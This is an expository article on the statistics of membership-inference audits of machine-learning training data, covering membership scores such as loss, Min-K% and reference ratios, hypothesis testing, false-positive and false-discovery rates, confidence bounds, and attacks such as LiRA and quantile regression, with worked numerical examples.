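# Statistical Guarantees and False-Positive Control in Membership-Inference Audits of Training Data

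## What a membership audit asks and how it becomes a statistical test

A membership-inference audit uses a trained machine-learning model's behaviour to infer whether the developer trained it on a particular piece of data, called the candidate record. The record may be a news article, a photograph, a hospital file or a benchmark question. It is a member if it was in the training set and a non-member otherwise. Developers of large language models rarely disclose their training sets, so outsiders usually cannot look the record up. They can instead compute a membership score, a number that tends to differ between members and non-members. The harder step is estimating how often a non-member would get a score that extreme.

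### From privacy attack to evidence

Genomics researchers were already studying how to tell whether a person's data was in a pool using only public summary statistics about the pool. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) applied the problem to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They worried, for example, that anyone who learns that a patient's record was used to train a model of a disease may learn that the patient has the disease. They queried models that Google's and Amazon's cloud services had trained on 10,000 retail records, and distinguished members from non-members with a median accuracy of 94% and 74% respectively. To learn how models respond to members and non-members, they trained shadow models, imitations of the target whose training data they knew. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) then linked the leak to overfitting, the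 gap between a model's average error on fresh data and on its training data, in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. They proved that overfitting is enough to make an attack possible but is not necessary, because a malicious training algorithm can hide membership information in a model that generalises well.

By 2023 researchers were using membership inference to gather evidence about what developers had done. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) applied it to copyrighted books, leaked benchmark questions and a model that was supposed to have forgotten certain books. To set the threshold for the copyright study, they used 50 books that ChatGPT had apparently memorised and 50 first published in 2023. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) called this kind of use a "training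 data proof" and rejected it. They argued that new texts differ from old ones in subject and wording, so an error rate measured on new texts may not hold for old ones, and that retraining a commercial model to measure the rate directly would be too expensive.

### Who audits

Rights holders have the most public reason to run a membership audit. Zhang and colleagues cite Getty Images' suit against Stability AI and the New York Times' suit against OpenAI. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) ran such an audit on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher with which one of them is affiliated. They showed OpenAI's models a paragraph beside three machine-made paraphrases, in all 24 possible orders, and counted how often the model picked the original. On paywalled passages, GPT-4o did better for books published before its training cutoff than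 for later ones, with an AUC of 0.82. Here the AUC is the chance that a random earlier book outscores a random later one, and 0.5 is guessing. But the comparison used only 24 books, the 95% interval ran from 0.60 to 0.96, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

Data-protection law has led privacy regulators to the same technique. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board took the view that the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, covers many models trained on personal data. According to *PANAME* (2025), an announcement by the French data-protection authority CNIL, a developer who wants a model to fall outside the GDPR must very often show that it resists privacy attacks. CNIL and its partners are building a software library for such tests. In a call for testers, the *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), they scheduled trials from April 2026 and publication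 for the autumn.

Benchmark makers audit for contamination because a model trained on the test questions can score well from memory. Developers also audit their own models. In *PrivacyGuard*, Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) describe a toolkit from Meta for measuring how much a model leaks. To demonstrate it, they trained eight image classifiers, each on about half of the same 50,000 images, and used seven as shadow models for the eighth. Because developers know which records are members, they can count an audit's errors, which the other auditors have to estimate.

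### The trace that training leaves

A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise these probabilities on the training text, which therefore tends to end up more predictable than it would otherwise have been. The loss on a text of n tokens is the average negative logarithm of their probabilities, and the perplexity is e raised to that loss:

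loss = −(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]

perplexity = exp(loss)

If a model gives the four tokens of "Harbour closed until Monday" probabilities of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, their negative natural logarithms are 2.303, 1.386, 0.693 and 0.223. These add up to 4.605, so the loss, which is their mean, is 1.151, and the perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, is 3.16. On average, the model is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 3.16 equally likely options. A lower loss or perplexity counts as evidence of membership.

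Shi and colleagues introduced Min-K%, the average log-probability of the K% least likely tokens in a text. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and that a training text contains fewer. With K = 50, the harbour notice scores (−2.303 − 1.386)/2 = −1.84. A score closer to zero would point more towards membership. Shi and colleagues used K = 20 in practice.

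Neither score can separate text that the model has memorised from text that is easy to predict anyway. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) searched GPT-2's output for memorised passages and found that the texts with the highest likelihood included the numbers from 1 to 100 and phrases repeated over and over. To correct for this, it used a second model for comparison. The usual form of this comparison, described in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023), is the reference ratio, which divides the record's perplexity under the audited model by its perplexity under a reference model, ideally one that did not train on the record. If the reference model's perplexity on the harbour notice is 4.00, the ratio is 3.16/4.00 = 0.79, which means that the audited model predicts the notice better than the reference model does.

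Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) give the best measurement so far of the trace's size in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated an official 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but replaced some of the data with their own documents. These came in 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty, and a coin toss decided which document in each pair went in. The institute's own run, with the same random seed and otherwise the same data, served as the reference. Inserting a document once, when it was new to the model, raised its log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token over its held-out partner. Applied to the harbour notice, that would lower the perplexity from 3.16 to 3.09.

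The trace of membership is therefore real but faint, and easily masked. arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted still gained 0.0421 per token between the two runs, nearly twice the effect of membership, apparently because the altered run contained similar papers. Repetition makes detection much easier, since the effect grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies for papers inserted up to 32 times. These figures come from one small model and one training stage, and every inserted copy started at the beginning of a context window, which favours detection.

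### What the auditor can see

Which of these scores an auditor can compute depends on their access to the model, and papers label levels of access inconsistently. Shi and colleagues call an interface that returns token probabilities "black-box". *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) calls the same interface "gray-box" and uses "black-box" when the auditor sees only generated text.

Many commercial services return only generated text, but an auditor can still estimate word probabilities from it by sampling repeatedly. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) give the model the opening of a text, record the first word it produces, and repeat this to see how often the true next word comes up. They drew 100 samples per word from open models but only 10 from commercial ones, to limit the cost. A word with a true probability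 of 2% will be missing from ten samples about four times in five, so they also give partial credit to words of similar meaning. Across GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku, the method caught 42% of members on average while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. The test set held 120 texts of each kind, so 5% is about six texts. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), which also used only generated text, found newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o harder to audit than older ones.

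With token probabilities, an auditor can compute loss, perplexity and Min-K% directly, without sampling. Some commercial interfaces have returned part of this information. Rosenblat and colleagues chose OpenAI's models partly because the service at the time returned the 20 most likely tokens at each step. An auditor who has the model's weights can also compute the exact probability of any text and inspect gradients and internal activations.

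The training recipe makes it possible to train a good reference model, which the weights alone cannot supply. Banaei and colleagues compared several reference models. Without one, the standard scores had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5 when the researchers pooled documents from different sources. The best reference was the twin run that differed only in the inserted documents, but no outside auditor would have such a model. A model trained by the same recipe with the data in a different order kept 92% of the twin's advantage over guessing. Few auditors will be able to train even that model, since they would need an open recipe, the original data and enough money for the training run.

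### From a score to a test

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, treated the attack as a hypothesis test, and Zhang and colleagues fitted the same idea to disputes over data. Imagine that a developer has collected a dataset containing the record x and now tosses a coin. On heads the developer deletes x and trains the model f on the rest; on tails x stays in. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that f came from the training without x. The alternative, H₁, is that it came from the training with x. The auditor chooses a test statistic, such as the reference ratio, and a threshold, and rejects the null if the statistic falls beyond the threshold on the side that points to membership. Two probabilities describe how good the test is:

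false-positive rate = Pr(reject H₀, given that H₀ is true)

true-positive rate, or power = Pr(reject H₀, given that H₁ is true)

In a membership audit, a false positive means accusing a developer of training on a record it did not use. Yeom and colleagues measure an attack by its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, which is zero for a test that flags members and non-members equally often.

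Auditors often also report a p-value, which is the probability, if the null were true, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. If 30 of 1,000 models trained without the harbour notice gave a ratio of 0.79 or lower, the p-value would be about 0.03. An auditor would then reject the null if the limit fixed in advance was 5%, but not if it was 1%. A p-value is valid if, for every limit α, the probability of getting a p-value of α or less when the null is true is at most α. A membership score alone does not have this guarantee, even if it separates members from non-members well.

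Nobody outside a large laboratory can train those thousand models, which is the core of Zhang and colleagues' objection. Auditors therefore often rank the candidate's score among the scores of known non-members instead, which gives a conformal p-value. This is a probability over texts for a fixed model, whereas the thousand-model example gave a probability over training runs for a fixed text. An error rate means little unless the auditor states whether it is calculated over texts or over training runs.

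A p-value of 0.03 means that, if the null hypothesis is true, a result at least this extreme has at most a 3% chance of occurring. It does not mean that there is a 3% chance that the developer is innocent. If a novel was begun after the model was finished, the null is certainly true and the chance of innocence is 100%, yet a valid test can still give up to 3% of such novels a p-value of 0.03 or less. To get from a p-value to a probability of membership, the auditor would also need to know how plausible membership was before the test and how often true members produce a result like this one.

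A large p-value does not show that the developer left the data out of training. A test with a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 6%, for example, misses 94% of members. Banaei and colleagues similarly note that an attack may fail because its statistic does not detect a trace that is present.

### One record, a list or a collection

The null hypothesis above concerned a single record, which is enough for a patient asking about one hospital file. A publisher with ten thousand articles might have a different question. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) separates three questions: whether the developer used this record, which of these records the developer used, and whether the developer used this collection.

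An auditor who wants to know which records were in the training data tests one null hypothesis per record and reports a list of those identified as members. The usual 5% limit on false positives applies to each test separately, so a long list can still include many non-members. If the publisher's articles were all non-members, testing ten thousand of them at 5% could still flag about five hundred. Niu and colleagues instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of non-members among the records listed, because a rights holder may take the list to a court or a regulator.

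The question about the collection has a single null hypothesis and a yes-or-no answer. Testing the collection as a whole lets weak signals add up. If an auditor instead tests 100 documents separately and applies a Bonferroni correction, at least one document must reach a p-value of 0.0005 before the auditor can reject any null at the 5% level. A slight shift in the same direction across all 100 documents might be convincing even if no single document comes near that threshold. However, rejecting the null for the collection doesn't identify which documents were used in training. In the version that Niu and colleagues use, the null is that scores in the collection follow the same distribution as scores of known non-members, so a rejection shows that the two sets of texts differ. Training could have caused that difference, but the sets may also have differed to begin with.

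## Why an accurate classifier is not a certified finding

Researchers usually test a membership score on records whose status they already know, and report how well it separates members from non-members. An auditor has an article of unknown status and wants to know how likely an accusation is to be wrong. Good separation in the researchers' test does not by itself establish that probability.

### Accuracy and AUC

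Accuracy is the share of records that an attack classifies correctly. If the test set has as many members as non-members, it is called balanced accuracy and equals

balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2

An attack that catches 90% of members and wrongly flags 30% of non-members has a balanced accuracy of 80%. An attack that catches 60% of members and never flags a non-member has the same balanced accuracy. A publisher could act on every positive from the second attack, but acting on every positive from the first would mean falsely accusing the developer of training on 30% of the articles it had not used.

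Accuracy can be high simply because most records in the test set are members. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, reproduced a published attack on three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled photographs. The attack was between 79% and 88% accurate, but it also flagged between 39% and 65% of the non-members as members, a figure that earlier papers had not reported. The test set had five members for every non-member, so labelling every image a member would have been 83% accurate, which is higher than the attack's accuracy on two of the three classifiers.

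Carlini and colleagues also objected to balanced accuracy because it is an average. They imagined one attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first can expose anyone. They then trained a classifier on half of CIFAR-10, an image dataset, and attacked it by labeling low-loss images as members. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%. Only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members, though the attack rated these most likely to be members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the attack was good at identifying non-members but could not reliably identify members.

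AUC avoids the choice of a threshold by averaging the TPR over every FPR from 0 to 100%. That includes FPRs above 50%, at which nobody would make an accusation, and Carlini and colleagues note that this range supplied more than half of the loss attack's AUC. In the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the reference ratio had an AUC of 0.767 and caught 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%. Adding Min-K% to the ratio raised the AUC to 0.816 and the TPR at that FPR to 5.0%. Dividing the ratio by an estimate of its standard error instead raised the AUC only to 0.778 but the TPR to 8.8%. An auditor who picked the score with the highest AUC would therefore have caught fewer members at a 1% FPR.

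### True positives at a low false-positive rate

Carlini and colleagues recommended fixing the false-positive rate (FPR) at a low level, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and reporting the true-positive rate there. On CIFAR-10, the loss attack had a true-positive rate of zero at an FPR of 0.1%, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. Their own likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, compares a record's score with scores from shadow models trained with and without that record. At low FPRs, it found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

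Most of the field has accepted that recommendation since 2021. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe a consensus on using the TPR at an extremely low FPR. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) treats an FPR of 0.1% as the rigorous audit standard and keeps balanced accuracy for cases where the two kinds of error are about equally serious. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts either the TPR at a low FPR or the precision at a fixed TPR.

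There is less agreement on how low the FPR should be. *DIME* (2026), which attacks image generators, uses 1% and associates that level with "individually-defensible membership claims". *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for language models, reports the TPR at 5%. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 4,000 models to run LiRA at scale, but still used AUC as its main measure because it is easier to plot. The AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. A publisher testing ten thousand articles that were not used in training would make about 10 false accusations at an FPR of 0.1% and about 500 at 5%.

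A low FPR is an average over the non-members in the test set, so a particular article may have a much higher risk of being falsely flagged. Banaei and colleagues first used a single threshold for arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. The arXiv non-members scored highest and so largely determined the threshold. An unused arXiv paper therefore had more than the nominal 1% chance of being a false positive, and an unused StackExchange post had less. When they gave each type of document its own threshold, the attack detected 52% of the StackExchange members but only 5.5% of the full arXiv papers. These separate rates are less stable because each threshold depends on only a few high-scoring non-members.

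### Precision depends on how many members there are

Precision is the share of accusations that are correct. If a fraction π of the candidates are members,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose the publisher tests 10,000 articles, of which the developer used 100, with the TPR of 3.8% and the FPR of 1% that Banaei and colleagues measured for the reference ratio. The test correctly flags about 4 of the 100 members and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 non-members. Only about 4% of the roughly 103 flagged articles were in the training data, even though the test's FPR was exactly 1%.

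The same test gives very different lists if the number of members changes:

| Members among 10,000 articles | Correct accusations | False accusations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 99.8 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 3.8 | 99 | 3.7% |
| 500 | 19 | 95 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 190 | 50 | 79% |

Rezaei and Liu ran the same attack on one of their CIFAR-100 classifiers, changing only the ratio of members to non-members among the test images. The attack's precision was 87% with five members per non-member, 58% with equal numbers, and 21% with five non-members per member. They connected this drop to the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a positive result without considering how common the condition is.

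Carlini and colleagues preferred the TPR and FPR to precision because neither depends on the share of members, which is often unknown. That makes sense for comparing attacks, but a publisher who wants to know how much of a list to believe needs the precision. Jebreel and colleagues therefore ask for a precision of at least 95% when 10% of candidates are members. By the formula, this requires a TPR at least 171 times the FPR. No attack can achieve that at an FPR of 1%, because the TPR would have to exceed 100%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack would have to catch at least 17% of members, and the reference ratio of Banaei and colleagues caught 0.19%.

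The 10% figure comes from a review of predictive models, such as classifiers of medical records, and Jebreel and colleagues consider it generous to the attacker. The true share might be much higher for a news site that crawlers visit every day, but then a high precision would mostly reflect that share rather than the test. If the developer used 90% of the articles, the test in the table would reach a precision of 97%, while picking articles at random would reach 90%. A precision figure is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the assumed share of members and the grounds for that assumption.

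The false discovery rate (FDR) is roughly the expected value of one minus the precision. It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate (FPR). *A Statistical Approach for Controlled Training Data Detection* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the FDR as the false-positive rate of binary classification. In the example with 100 members, the FPR is 1%, but about 96% of the accusations are false.

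### A measured error rate is an estimate

So far the FPR has been a known number. In practice an auditor estimates it by running the test on known non-members, and a small sample can look much better than the truth. Suppose that the publisher has 300 articles that the developer certainly did not use, fixes a threshold without looking at their scores, and finds that none of them exceeds it. The measured FPR is zero. If the true FPR were p, and the 300 articles were independent draws, the probability of seeing no false positives would be

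(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The probability of a clean result, meaning no false positives, falls to 5% when the true false-positive rate (FPR), p, is 0.0099. Any lower FPR would produce a clean result more than 5% of the time, so the publisher can claim only that the true rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. For a clean result on n records, this upper bound is approximately 3/n.

If there are some false positives, the auditor can use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which comes from the binomial distribution. Suppose that k of n known non-members exceed the threshold. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves

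C(n, 0) p⁰(1 − p)ⁿ + C(n, 1) p¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i records from n. The left-hand side is the probability of k or fewer false positives, so the bound is the rate at which a result this good would have only a 5% chance. With k = 0 the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. With 3 false positives in 300, the measured rate is 1% and the upper bound is 2.6%. NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example from quality control with 4 defective items in a sample of 20. The upper limit there is 40%, and it would be the same for 4 false positives among 20 known non-members.

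Scholz (2007) explains that such bounds are "exact" in the sense that, whatever the true rate is, the procedure gives a bound at or above it at least 95% of the time, and more often for some rates. The 95% describes repeated samples of non-members, not the probability that the FPR lies below this particular bound.

It takes a lot of evidence to show that an error rate is low. To show at 95% confidence that the FPR is no more than 0.1%, an auditor needs 2,995 known non-members with no false positives among them, and to show that it is no more than 0.001%, about 300,000. Banaei and colleagues report a TPR of 79% at an FPR of 1% for arXiv papers that they inserted eight times, but they had only about 100 matched non-members for that comparison, so a single score determined the threshold. They warn readers not to treat the result as precise. Even if they had fixed the threshold beforehand and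 seen no false positives among 100 papers, the 95% upper bound on the FPR would have been about 3%.

The calculation also assumes that the non-members are independent and that they resemble the unused articles among the candidates. Three hundred articles that include thirty copies of one news-agency story contain less information than three hundred different articles. A larger sample does not correct for non-members that differ from the unused candidates.

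### A threshold tuned on labelled records

The publisher in the last example fixed the threshold before looking at the 300 scores. Many auditors instead choose the threshold using labelled records and then report the error rate on those same records, which usually understates the true error rate.

Suppose the publisher wants an FPR of 1% and sets the threshold at the fourth-highest of the 300 non-member scores, so that exactly three exceed it. The measured rate is 1%, but the true rate is above 1% whenever three or fewer of the 300 scores came from the top 1% of the whole distribution of non-member scores. By the binomial formula, the chance of that is 65%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) reports similar results from simulations. When thresholds were set so that the measured error met the target, only about half of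 the resulting classifiers had a true error below the target.

That paper's remedy is to raise the threshold through the ranked scores until the chance that the true FPR exceeds the target is acceptably small. If the publisher uses the highest of the 300 scores as the threshold, the chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if the highest score cannot give the required guarantee, no lower one can. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, an auditor using this method therefore needs at least 299 known non-members. Because the method uses only the ranks, it works for any score, though a crude score detects fewer members.

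Another common practice is to set the threshold on shadow models and apply it to the audited model. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested this by training 256 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and treating each in turn as the target. They aimed for an FPR of 0.001%. When they set the threshold using the target's own membership labels, which an outside auditor would not have, they got no false positives and 100% precision. This was almost inevitable, because each model had about 25,000 non-members and 0.001% of 25,000 is a quarter of one image. When they took the threshold from the other models, and had trained the classifiers with ordinary precautions against overfitting, LiRA's average FPR was 0.033%, or 33 times the intended rate, and it varied enormously across targets. If 1% of candidates were members,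 the average precision was 67%. A version of the attack that estimates one common variance for all images had an average FPR of 0.002%, so part of the failure came from how LiRA models the scores.

They also found that chance heavily affects which records an attack flags. In 12 repetitions that differed only in random seed, LiRA flagged 4,833 training images at least once at the 0.001% setting, but only 367 in all 12. The overall ranking of images from most to least exposed was much more stable. A developer can use a ranking to decide where to look for leaks, but someone accusing a developer of training on a particular image needs that image to be flagged consistently.

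Hu and colleagues tested tuned thresholds on language models as a baseline for their own method, which compares each text with machine-generated paraphrases. They fine-tuned GPT-2, Pythia and GPT-Neo on parts of three text collections. For each of four standard scores, they used 100 labelled texts to choose the threshold that caught the most members while keeping the share of false accusations on those texts within 10%. On the test sets, these thresholds exceeded the 10% limit in 34 of the 36 combinations of score, model and collection. One of the other two caught only 6% of the members.

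Some of the attacks that failed were highly accurate. On WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia texts, the loss score identified between 93% and nearly 100% of the members, yet between 14.5% and 17.9% of its accusations were false. Choosing the most powerful threshold that passes a check favours thresholds that passed by luck, which can easily happen with only 100 texts. WikiMIA's members and non-members also come from different years, which can distort any comparison between them. The difference in years cannot fully explain the failures, however, because the loss score also exceeded the limit on XSum, a set of BBC news texts that the researchers split at random. There, 13% to 16% of its accusations were false.

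The lowercase score, which compares a text's loss with the loss on a lowercase copy, did far worse. About 48% of its accusations on WikiMIA were false. Sampling error alone can hardly explain this, because a threshold that bad would almost never pass a 10% check on 100 texts drawn from the same mix. The labelled texts may have differed from the test texts, or there may have been no useful threshold that met the limit. Hu and colleagues say only that such results depend heavily on the choice of validation set. An auditor in a real dispute would have no labelled test set for detecting the problem.

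### What a certified conclusion requires

A conclusion is certified, in the sense used here, if it comes with an error bound that someone has proved. For the publisher to certify that the developer trained on one of its articles, it would need:

- **A stated null hypothesis.** "The developer did not train on this article" is a start, but the publisher must also say whether training on a syndicated copy would count as training on the article.
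- **A stated source of randomness.** The publisher must say whether the error rate refers to draws of comparison articles, to training runs, or to coin tosses that it made before publication.
- **A rule fixed in advance.** The publisher has to choose the score, the threshold and the list of candidates before it sees how the candidates score. If it uses known non-members to set the threshold, it can fix the procedure for doing so, and the error calculation has to allow for that step.
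- **A bound proved under named assumptions.** The publisher might prove, for example, that the FPR is at most 1% if the scores of the known non-members and of an unused candidate are exchangeable, meaning that putting them in a different order would not change their joint distribution. The developer can then challenge that assumption directly, for instance by showing that the comparison articles are all newer than the candidate.

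## Three meanings of the false-positive rate

Suppose the publisher tells a court that its test has a 1% false-positive rate. This may mean that if the developer trained the model many times without the disputed article, the test would produce an accusation for 1% of the resulting models. It may mean that the test flags 1% of other articles that were not in the present model's training data. If the publisher put a randomly drawn mark into the article before publication, it may mean that the draw had a 1% chance of producing a false accusation. An auditor who has measured one of these probabilities may know nothing about the other two.

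### Where the chance comes from

In the formulas below, x is the candidate record, f is the audited model and T(f, x) is the membership score. S is the set of scores that lead to an accusation, such as all losses below a threshold.

The coin toss that decides whether the developer deletes x or keeps it comes from Zhang and colleagues. They introduced it because "the developer did not train on x" is too vague to have a probability. The phrase leaves open which other training sets to consider, and whether these may contain a slightly different copy of x. With the coin toss, the two possible training sets differ only in x, which can be a single text or an entire collection. If D₀ is the developer's dataset without x, the false-positive rate is

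retraining rate = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f varies over training runs on D₀

The record is fixed, and the randomness comes from training, for example from the initial parameter values and the order of the data.

An auditor can avoid retraining by holding the model fixed and scoring other records. If C is a population of non-members,

comparison rate = Pr[T(f, x′) ∈ S], where x′ varies over C

The publisher estimated this rate by running its test on 300 unused articles. According to *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), several studies of language models do the same by setting one threshold on known non-members and reporting the average share it flags.

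A publisher can also create the chance itself, by drawing x at random from a set A of alternatives before publication. It might add a random nine-digit number to each article. Later it ranks the number it drew among the other possible numbers by the model's loss, and accuses the developer if the drawn number is among the k lowest:

random-choice rate = Pr[rank of x in A ≤ k], where x varies over A and f over training runs without x

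If the draw did not influence the model, this rate is at most k divided by the number of alternatives, however the model behaves.

### An example in which the rates disagree

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the retraining rate is 1/2 and the comparison rate is zero. Suppose a model trained without x has a loss of either 0 or 1 on x, with equal probability, and a loss of 1 on every other record outside its training set. The auditor accuses the developer if the loss on x is below 0.5. Half the training runs without x would then produce a false accusation. But if the auditor measures the false-positive rate on other non-members, the result is zero however many are tested, because they all have a loss of 1.

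Now suppose that x is one of 100 alternatives and that the publisher drew one of them at random. The publisher accuses the developer only if the alternative it drew has the lowest loss, with ties broken at random. If the loss on x is 0, the publisher makes a false accusation only if it drew x, which has a probability of 1%. If the loss on x is 1, all 100 alternatives tie, and the probability of a false accusation is again 1%, so the random-choice rate is 1%. A publisher that drew x would still have a 50.5% chance of making a false accusation, but the 1% rate is an average over all 100 equally likely draws, only one of which is x.

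Real models are less extreme, but a record's score does depend on the training run. Hayes and colleagues estimated how often LiRA correctly identified each text used to train a 140-million-parameter language model. For many texts the rate was close to 50%, and the verdict could change with the random seed that sets the order of the data. Those texts were members, whereas the retraining rate concerns non-members. But LiRA also gave high scores to some non-members in the same experiment, even though it adjusts for how predictable each text is. Non-members made up 287 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts, compared with about 500 expected from random guessing.

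### Shadow models and the retraining rate

LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack by Carlini and colleagues, estimates how the score of one particular record varies between training runs. The ideal test would compare the probability of obtaining the audited model by training with x to the probability of obtaining it by training without x. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, no test with the same false-positive rate has more power than one that sets a threshold on this ratio. Nobody can calculate the probability of obtaining a particular set of network parameters, so the attack looks only at the model's output on x. For an image with a known label, the steps are:

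1. Draw random datasets of the kind the developer used, and train shadow models on them, half with x and half without.
2. Record the probability p that each shadow model assigns to the correct label of x, and convert it to φ = log(p/(1 − p)). The raw probabilities pile up near 0 and 1, but the converted values roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of φ for the models trained with x, and do the same for the models trained without it. This gives two normal curves.
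4. Calculate φ for the audited model, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve.
5. Accuse the developer if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

Suppose φ averages 5 in models trained with the image and 2 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The audited model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, so φ is log(99), or 4.6. The likelihood ratio is about 27, which is evidence of membership. For an easier image, φ might average 4.5 even in models trained without it. The same probability of 0.99 would then give a ratio of 0.93, which is no evidence of membership. The loss attack treats both cases alike because it uses one threshold for all images.

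LiRA's shadow models trained without x are draws from a null hypothesis slightly different from the one Zhang and colleagues define. Zhang and colleagues fix the dataset as the developer's own minus x and vary only the training run, while LiRA also draws a new dataset for each shadow model.

Carlini and colleagues describe offline LiRA, a version that needs less computation because it uses only shadow models trained without x. It calculates the probability that such a model would have a φ at least as high as the audited model's. In the example with a mean of 2, this probability is 0.5%, which estimates the retraining rate of a test that flags x as training data whenever φ is 4.6 or more. The estimate depends on the fitted normal curve. An exact test would instead count how many of the N shadow models reached that value, but its target rate could not be set below 1/N. With 128 shadow models,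 any rate below about 0.8% is therefore an extrapolation from the curve.

The false-positive rates in published LiRA experiments are usually comparison rates. Researchers choose one threshold for the likelihood ratio and count the non-member images whose ratios exceed it. An auditor who cites a result at a 0.1% false-positive rate therefore cannot say that a particular image had a 0.1% chance of a false accusation across training runs.

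Offline LiRA also has little power against carefully trained models. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues reran the attack on CIFAR-10. Against classifiers trained with the original recipe, full LiRA identified 10.3% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Stronger precautions against overfitting reduced this to 2.7%, and starting from a network pretrained on other images reduced it further to 0.5%. Against these pretrained classifiers, offline LiRA identified 0.097% of members, no more than an auditor would identify by flagging 0.1% of images at random.

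### Quantile regression and the comparison rate

A single threshold for all records does not account for some records being easier to predict than others. LiRA corrects for this by retraining. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2023) instead holds the audited model fixed and uses other non-members to learn a separate threshold for each record.

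The attack first uses the audited model to score known non-members from the same population as the candidates. A higher score means the model is more confident in the correct label. The attack then trains a second model to predict, from a record's features, the score that only a share α of similar non-members would exceed. This prediction, q(x), is the threshold for record x, and the attack flags x as a member if its score is at least q(x).

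To learn such thresholds, the second model minimises the pinball loss, which for a threshold q and an actual score s is

pinball loss = the larger of α(q − s) and (1 − α)(s − q)

With α = 1%, the loss is 0.99 for a threshold one unit below the score and 0.01 for a threshold one unit above it. Because of this 99-to-1 ratio, the average loss is lowest when 1% of the scores lie above the threshold.

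Bertran and colleagues prove that the thresholds with the lowest expected pinball loss have a comparison rate of exactly α. The proof assumes that the scores have a continuous distribution and that the second model can raise or lower all its thresholds by the same amount. At any other rate, such a shift would reduce the loss. If the model can also shift the thresholds of chosen groups separately, the rate is α within each group. An auditor could use this to keep the rate at 1% both among arXiv papers and among StackExchange posts, which a common threshold failed to do in the OLMo 2 experiment. Both results describe the best thresholds for the whole population, which a model trained on a finite sample only approximates, so Bertran and colleagues measured the actual rate on further non-members.

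The groups cannot shrink to a single record because, as they note, a fixed model gives a fixed record only one score, leaving no distribution from which to take a quantile. With both f and x fixed, the test either flags x or does not. In the example by Zhang and colleagues, quantile regression would learn from thousands of ordinary records and still falsely flag x whenever the loss on x was 0.

### What the two methods cost

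Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most of their datasets and 64 for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. They saw diminishing benefits beyond 64 models. Training one CIFAR-10 model took about six minutes, so training 256 took about 26 hours. The same shadow models can be used to test every candidate if each candidate is in half of the training sets, but new candidates require new models trained on data that includes them. Bertran and colleagues needed about 30 GPU minutes for an attack on CIFAR-10, or four hours including the search for good training settings. On ImageNet they needed 16 hours, or 128 with the search. They lacked the computing power to repeat LiRA on ImageNet with 64 shadow models, so they ran it with up to eight.

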